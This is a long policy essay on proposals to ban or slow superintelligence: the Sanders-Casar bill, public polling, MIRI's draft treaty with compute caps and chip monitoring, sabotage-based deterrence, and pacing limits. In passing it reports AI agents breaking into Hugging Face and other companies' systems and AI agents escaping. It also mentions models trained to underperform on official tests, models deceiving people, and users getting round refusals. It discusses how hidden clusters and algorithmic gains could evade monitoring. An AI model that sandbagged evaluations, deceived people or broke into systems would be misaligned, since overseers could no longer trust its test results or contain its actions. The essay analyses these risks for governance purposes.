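The central provision is a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce it. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise the system's destruction.

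The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines by training compute. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it combined 22 existing agencies, and no comparable set of AI agencies exists. A president could also end the pause early by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

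The pause would cover many AI projects. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had already counted more than 30 models above the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. But the bill would stop the leading companies from developing successors to their main products.

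After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before deployment. Only superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs would remain illegal.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also dissolve companies that broke it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Penalties this severe make sense if the sponsors are right about the danger, since a fine might not deter a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars.

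Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The environmental group Food & Water Watch has a petition titled *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which suggests that the bill also appeals to people outside AI safety circles.

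The safety organisations are less united in their support. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but thought "a more measured approach is necessary". His group wants Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable agreement.

The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, where even much weaker AI bills had struggled. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce it. Casar has said his priority for the new Congress is a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

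### Applying the bill to a current model

The most advanced AI at the end of 2026 can prove famous theorems but is mediocre at ordinary office work. In November, AI was good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. In the same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%.

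Under the first part of the bill's definition, the model is a superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It probably does if the standard is a typical adult, since it can answer more questions about law, chemistry and medicine than almost anyone, and it writes better code. If the standard is a competent professional in each field, the model is far better in mathematics but worse in many other fields. In Epoch AI's results, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor but not as well as an employee, so whether they met the standard on that task would depend on which of the two the law used for comparison.

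The result also depends on which tasks the regulator chooses. Suppose the official list has 100 tasks. The model beats people at all 30 tasks in mathematics and programming, but at only 15 of the 70 that involve planning, editing and judgement. Its total is 45 out of 100, so it is legal. If the regulator adds 20 mathematical tasks and the same model beats people at all of them, its total rises to 65 out of 120, or 54%, and it becomes illegal.

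The second part of the definition covers whether the model could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ability to prove theorems doesn't show that it could. A model that can't complete a week of an analyst's work to a good standard probably can't run a long secret campaign against every government on Earth either. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that many copies working together can do things their developers did not expect. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, made this part less certain by including "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, since people could argue that a good propaganda tool does that.

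The model would probably be illegal anyway, because of the bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, examined this list. It contains six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a system with any one of them would be banned. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The ban would cover developing, possessing and funding such a system, as well as using it inside a company.

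When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw leading companies' existing models, which seems right given the sponsors' description. The definition of superintelligence therefore matters less in practice than it first appears to, because one warning sign would be enough for the ban to apply. A court might never have to decide whether the theorem-proving model exceeds human ability in most domains.

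The sponsors may expect companies to repair such models rather than delete them, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with weapons, although users often find ways round the refusal. The ability to deceive people, which is also on the list, is much harder to remove because a model needs the same ability to write a convincing villain or play poker well.

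### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But Marcus (2026) opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the day it was announced. One of his reasons was that the proposal is "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He also worried that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. Whoever chose the tests in the example above would decide which companies could stay in business. A company could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the official tests.

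Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the reply that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, and that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. US drug law, for example, covers chemicals "substantially similar" to certain banned drugs, and juries hear from chemists about whether a particular substance qualifies.

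The comparison is limited because a chemist usually knows which molecule he is making, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do largely after training it. Criminal law is supposed to give people fair warning of what is illegal, and American courts can strike down statutes that are too vague to do so. The bill's penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. That standard might protect a developer whose model had an unexpected ability, but it would give little protection for the listed traits, since the sponsors have said publicly that current models already have some of them.

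A better draft could solve much of this problem by requiring the department to publish its tests in advance, state which humans it will use for comparison and give developers a way to get a ruling before they start training. The lines would still be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. The objection is therefore strong against prison sentences under the present wording, but much weaker against the idea of a ban.

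### Whether anyone could meet the conditions for lifting a ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, raised a different problem with FLI's statement. He argued that scientists can't easily agree that superintelligence is safe without one to study, so someone would have to build it. If private companies weren't allowed to, a government or group of governments presumably would. The ban, which FLI intended as protection against concentrated power, would then create a state monopoly over the most powerful technology in history.

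Supporters can reply that engineers often use theory, simulations and smaller prototypes to establish a good deal about safety before they build anything at full scale. In his comment on the statement, Bengio says he wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Researchers could make progress on that design question with weaker models.

This reply is hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that lessons from weaker systems will probably fail with a superintelligence. If MIRI is right, experiments on weaker systems could never justify the scientific consensus FLI requires, and a conditional ban would in practice be permanent unless someone developed a much stronger theory. Anyone who thinks the lessons do carry over can answer Ball, but has less reason to think that the first superintelligence would be fatal. It would still be consistent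 to think that the lessons carry over only partly, and that it would take decades of research to know how far.

Ball's worry about a monopoly is reasonable, but the statement does not make one inevitable. Its prohibition has no exception for governments, so a state that built superintelligence in secret would also be violating it. A statute meant to bind the armed forces and intelligence agencies should name them, because American courts generally presume that "person" does not include the federal government unless the law indicates otherwise.

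In Stuart Russell's view, FLI is only asking for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. He said FLI's statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Regulators already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and this is not generally called a ban on medicine.

Russell is right about the first condition, but his description leaves out the second, strong public buy-in. A drug company doesn't need that once it has shown that a medicine works, but under FLI's statement the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. There may be good reasons to give the public that power, because even a safe superintelligence could put most people out of work, but it goes beyond a safety requirement. Medicines regulators also let companies develop a drug and test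 it on volunteers before approving it for sale, while FLI would prohibit development itself. Russell's defence doesn't cover the Sanders-Casar bill, because that ban has no conditions that a developer could meet.

### Permanence and acting alone

Marcus objected strongly to the bill's permanence. He could accept a pause, perhaps even of several years, but thought a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, that would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had enough alignment, control and oversight.

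Marcus likes this version because it gives companies a standard to aim for. Under a permanent ban, a company that solved alignment could only lobby Congress for repeal, whereas under Aguirre's wording it could apply for permission. The wording also shows how similar a conditional ban is to a very strict licence. The main difference is who has to be persuaded. FLI's statement requires scientists in general and the public to agree, while Aguirre's wording requires the agreement of one authority. That would be easier to organise, but the industry could also capture a single authority more easily.

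Any later Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban. Its supporters might say that lifting it should be that hard. A decision that could affect the survival of humanity should perhaps require an act of Congress rather than an official's approval.

Marcus also called a ban by one country "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Trump made a similar argument at the United Nations in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the US government to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and to use export controls to stop other countries from developing it. But the American pause would start at once, without waiting for an agreement that might take years or never be reached.

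How serious this is depends on whether the country that wins the race could control a superintelligence. If it could, letting China win would be a disaster for the United States. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, and stopping alone would at least take some of the fastest developers out of the race. Most people are unsure which is true, and for them a ban is much more attractive if rivals accept it too. MIRI has drafted a treaty for such a joint ban.

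### What the polls show

Axios wrote that even if the bill doesn't pass, it shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. The polls suggest he is right, although they measure worry about AI much better than they measure support for a ban.

FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before it published its statement. A sample of that size has a random error of only about two percentage points either way, so the wording of the questions matters more. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025. Two later American polls come from organisations that do not campaign on AI. One is *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The other is a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, which Our World in Data included in *No matter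 how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

| Poll | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, US, autumn 2025 | Superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| FLI, US, autumn 2025 | Support for robust regulation of AI | 73% |
| FLI, US, autumn 2025 | Support for the status quo of unregulated development | 5% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Support for outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
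| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Support for making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC, US, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

FLI's 64% is the best American evidence here of public support for a prohibition, because the question closely matches the first condition in the statement. It also suggests that superintelligence lacks the public buy-in that FLI set as its second condition. But people can easily agree that something dangerous should wait until scientists consider it safe without having thought about how long the wait might be, what medical research it might delay or whether China would wait too. Some of the 64% would probably change their minds if they learned that the wait might last several decades.

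Tegmark drew a much bolder conclusion from the same survey. Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who supported unregulated development. This counts everyone else as an opponent of a race, including people who had no opinion. It also treats a question about unregulated development as a question about a race. Someone who wanted companies to build superintelligence as soon as possible under government inspection would not support unregulated development, and so would be counted in the 95%. At least 31% of the sample neither supported the status quo nor said that superintelligence should wait. FLI's survey does support the claim that nearly two thirds of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait, which is already a striking result.

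AP-NORC's figure is also 64%, but its poll asked about the pace of AI development. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. People who want a permanent ban would say AI is moving too fast, but so would people who only want companies to test their products for longer or who are worried about their jobs. The Quinnipiac question was closer to the organisations' main fear because it was about human survival. However, the result combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Neither poll shows that most Americans would vote for the Sanders-Casar bill.

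The British survey is useful because the same people answered questions about a ban and a milder alternative. A clear majority supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI, but support for compulsory proof of safety was 27 percentage points higher. At least some people who did not support a ban were therefore willing to make developers prove the technology was safe. ControlAI paid for the survey, and "smarter-than-human" is a vaguer and perhaps more alarming phrase than a statute would use. Even so, a politician who read only these polls would have good reason to think strict AI rules are popular, and would probably choose a safety test over a permanent ban.

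## An international agreement to stop or slow development

A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on, so several organisations want governments to accept limits together. MIRI has written the most detailed proposal, a treaty text of fifteen articles that its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too but other countries did not, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

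### Who would run MIRI's agreement, and what it would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and set the technical rules. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

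Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest treating Taiwan in an AI agreement as it is treated under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A regulator would find this as hard to test as the similar wording in the Sanders-Casar bill. But the definition would matter little, because the limits apply to training compute, and the coalition would treat any unauthorised training run that exceeded them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

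Developers would need no permission for a training run of up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code, give inspectors supervised access to their data and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval at the site before training began. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The limit would be 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

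These limits are strict. The upper one is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models, so people would keep their current chatbots, but nobody could train much better ones. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose to limit training compute because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

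### Registering and monitoring chips

Software is easy to copy and hide, so the agreement would mostly control hardware. It would measure computing capacity in H100s, chips that Nvidia designed for AI. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of them, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

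Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. The team's own schedule allows one day for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000 and a hundred days for those above 100, but about two years for the rest. Even a government acting in good faith would therefore probably miss the treaty's deadline.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building. Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

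Inspectors would also have to tell whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would make training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they couldn't verify what a facility was doing, it would have to switch its chips off.

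This assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the team thought these models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. The team warned that once models could do much of AI research, inspectors would need to check what people used them for, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. The assumption looks much weaker now that teams of AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need controls on use from the start.

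### How long sixteen chips would take

The registration threshold and the training limits are meant to work together. Someone with 16 H100s could train a model without registering the cluster, so whether the threshold is low enough depends on how long a banned training run would take on that many chips.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit precision, which is less exact but often good enough for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their maximum speed:

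- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second
- Time to reach 10^22 operations: about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to reach 10^24 operations: about 63 million seconds, or two years

A hobbyist is unlikely to pass the lower limit by accident, and someone trying to cheat would need two years to reach the upper limit. At 16-bit precision, reaching either limit would take twice as long.

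Better algorithms would change this quickly. The team cites one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when the agreement begins.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
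| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the run would take fewer than 10^22 operations, and anyone could do it legally without telling the inspectors. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut the registration size to a third every year, which would bring it down to a single chip in about two and a half years. One good idea could suddenly cause much of the same drop in the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is thought to have reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would cut the two years to about 100 days.

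### Whether anyone can restrict research

For this reason, the draft would restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many separate sites. A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10^24 operations in about a week if software made them work together efficiently. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

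Scher and colleagues argue that governments could enforce limits on AI research because few people do the research that matters most. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

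This would make a large secret project risky for everyone involved. But the team accepts that a new approach to AI might require only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Interviews will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret laboratory will need fewer people who might talk.

The precedents for restricting technical information are mixed. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The United States controlled encryption as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway. Legal limits would probably slow the improvement of algorithms without stopping it. That would keep the chip rules effective for longer, but not for the decades that MIRI thinks alignment research may need.

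### Whether China would comply

Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Each would check the results with its own satellites, spies and analysts, so neither would have to trust the other.

Either country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would leave the suspicion unresolved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the team used as a model, one country can't block an inspection alone, because it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it.

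Intelligence agencies could probably find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips from its buildings, heat and power supply. The team is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000 chips, and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about 12 days, or one about thirty times as large in a year. Even the year-long run might not be a disaster, because developers had trained about 30 models on a similar or larger scale by 2025 and none was a superintelligence. The danger would come from combining a hidden cluster with several years of improvements in algorithms.

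Whether China would want to cheat depends on whether its leaders think they could control a superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would see a secret project as a chance to beat its rivals, and this applies to the US as much as to China.

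The main alternative is for the United States to race ahead and use its lead to make superintelligence safe before China builds one. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher objected that this plan leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved might accept that, but a lead of a few months is much less useful to anyone less confident. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up this lead.

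### Enforcement against countries outside

Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to get AI chips, because members would need the technical body's permission to sell them chips or chipmaking machines. If one of these countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member that took such action would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

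The country under attack would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers doubt that this covers a strike against a threat that is not yet imminent. The team's precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Bombing a data centre in Russia would be far more dangerous because Russia, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

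The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also only a partly encouraging precedent. It has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them too. Miotti finds it encouraging that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record depends on states choosing not to use weapons they have, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would have to stop every state from ever building one.

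A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. A small country might comply, but it's hard to imagine China or the United States doing so, because either would probably be leaving in order to use its chips.

### Ending the halt, and who would hold power during it

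The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might have to last for decades. It does not set exact conditions for ending. They suggest that before the agreement ends, alignment researchers should have a record of success over several years, and experts should agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. They do not include public support, which FLI made a condition in its statement.

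Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could resume development. This would let a cautious government stop an impatient one from restarting, but it would also let either prolong the halt for its own advantage, for instance because its rival stood to gain more from new AI.

Dean Ball's fear that a ban would lead to a state monopoly applies here too, since the halt might end with a single project that governments supervise. Even before then, the United States and China would have great power over everyone else's computing. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections. The two governments probably wouldn't sign otherwise, but this gives the most privacy to the agencies that other countries have most reason to fear.

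Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central data centres and lists of AI researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. This argument assumes that someone can control a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely with present methods. For a reader who agrees with MIRI, the better reply is that a temporary concentration of power is preferable to extinction. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far away will see the agreement as a real loss of freedom now in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

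### Other designs

ControlAI's 20-year plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with national bans. International institutions would come next, to stop the bans from collapsing because of rivalry between states. The plan would not be secure until those institutions existed.

Miotti had already helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would have imposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In his 2026 article, he argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and lead other countries into an agreement. Countries that stay out would face pressure through measures such as export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. He doesn't mention air strikes, which makes the proposal easier to support but leaves open what happens if sanctions fail.

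PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and again to deploy it. They could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI counts a general system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations in training or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

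GPT-4 was released in 2023, and companies now sell many models that are more capable. A treaty on these terms would therefore stop most current development, though it would allow ten times as much training compute as MIRI's draft. Requiring every country to sign would also give each one a reason to hold out for concessions. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a PauseAI text that goes further, under which a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for reasons including the values its developers had given it.

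CAIS has taken a simpler message to the public. Its Team Human campaign recruited YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. People who sign the campaign's statement "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking AI chips, creating a watchdog like the IAEA and getting the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together.

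The campaign also endorses FLI's conditional ban on superintelligence, but it gives no figure for how fast other development should go. The lack of a figure probably helps it attract people with different worries. One creator signed because of the attack on Hugging Face, another because of misinformation, and a third mainly to protect the environment. Negotiators would still need a figure, and these supporters might not agree on one.

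A milder agreement could let development continue by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. Development would pause if the risks proved unacceptable. More governments might sign this than a ban, but it would rely on auditors recognising danger in time, which MIRI thinks they can't reliably do.

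### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might dominate the world if it could control the system, and everyone might die if it could not. Each side would therefore threaten to wreck the other's project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the possible methods as cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on them and their energy supply.

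The three men call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. The CAIS Action Fund called the strategy the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. CAIS and its lobbying arm have promoted both a threat of sabotage and a negotiated slowdown.

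Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty, argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat of sabotage would not work. Hendrycks's main example of a project that should trigger sabotage is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing research with no human help. Abecassis thinks waiting until then would be dangerously late. A rival could also approach that point in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, and foreign spies might not be able to tell how far it had got.

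He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to a saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both carried on more slowly. Because the risk of a delay is small compared with the prospect of world dominance, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter such a rival, and the confrontation could then become a general war.

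Wildeford reaches a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, treating it as a promising way to slow both sides but not to halt them permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only option left, which would be dangerously unstable.

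Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say that in most projections, months or years pass between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to act. They also think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make inspections more attractive, so deterrence could lead to an agreement that suspicious governments would otherwise refuse.

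Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race would be dangerous anyway, and fear of sabotage might well bring some governments to negotiate. Their case is weaker where it relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. They advise against protecting projects from sabotage in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, but the UN panel thought the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident was that companies had neglected basic cybersecurity. Better security would keep out criminals and make it harder for AI agents to escape, and much of it would keep out foreign saboteurs too. If companies take the panel's advice, governments that threaten sabotage will have to rely increasingly on missiles.

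MIRI accepts the use of force in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and the draft treaty allows the same. MIRI wants the threshold for using force set early in development, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect than a model's abilities, and a country that crossed the threshold would still be some way from superintelligence. The disadvantage is that states would be threatening to bomb buildings that might contain nothing dangerous.

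### Political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often seems to be missing until something suddenly creates it, such as a near miss or a surge of public concern. The incidents of summer 2026 were roughly such a near miss. They led to warnings and a bill in Congress, but in September Trump still described superintelligence as a race. Team Human cites a poll in which 68% of American voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but an agreement would also need political will in Beijing.

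MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once. In the sequence it sketches, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits while jointly testing ways to verify compliance, and other countries would join the agreement.

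Arms control has often advanced in stages like these, but slowly. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms improved at the rate in the table for nine years, a model of a given ability would need about one twenty-thousandth of the compute, and registering chip clusters would no longer restrain anyone. The trend may not last that long, and leaders can move faster when they are frightened. Still, each year that governments spend building the trust to sign MIRI's treaty makes it harder to enforce.

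Governments could begin by recording accurately where AI chips are. This record would help to enforce any of these agreements and would also support deterrence. Compiling it after a crisis would take years, and governments can start now without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

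## Limits on the pace of progress and on AI that improves AI

A treaty like MIRI's could take years to negotiate, and many people who worry about the speed of AI development want to limit its pace rather than stop it. Under their proposals, developers could keep building more capable systems, but only up to a certain level or at a certain speed, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

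The Sanders-Casar bill would bar companies from ever building a superintelligence, whereas a limit on pace might eventually allow a company to build one if it could show at every step that people would stay in control. The best-known case for such a limit is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which the head of Anthropic wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would expect less from the extra time, since it doubts that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence.

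### What a limit could measure

Training compute is the easiest thing to limit, because inspectors can compare a developer's estimate with the chips and electricity used. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models. A company could also have an existing model write training material for a new one, and leave the first model's compute out of its estimate.

Regulators could instead limit capability by testing each model. Any single test becomes less useful as models approach the highest score they can get. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on it in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A rule limiting gains to two points a year would have been very strict in 2020 but would have restrained nobody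 by 2025. Epoch AI's index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests. A company could still train a model to do badly on the tests, or give testers a version without the software tools that make it most useful.

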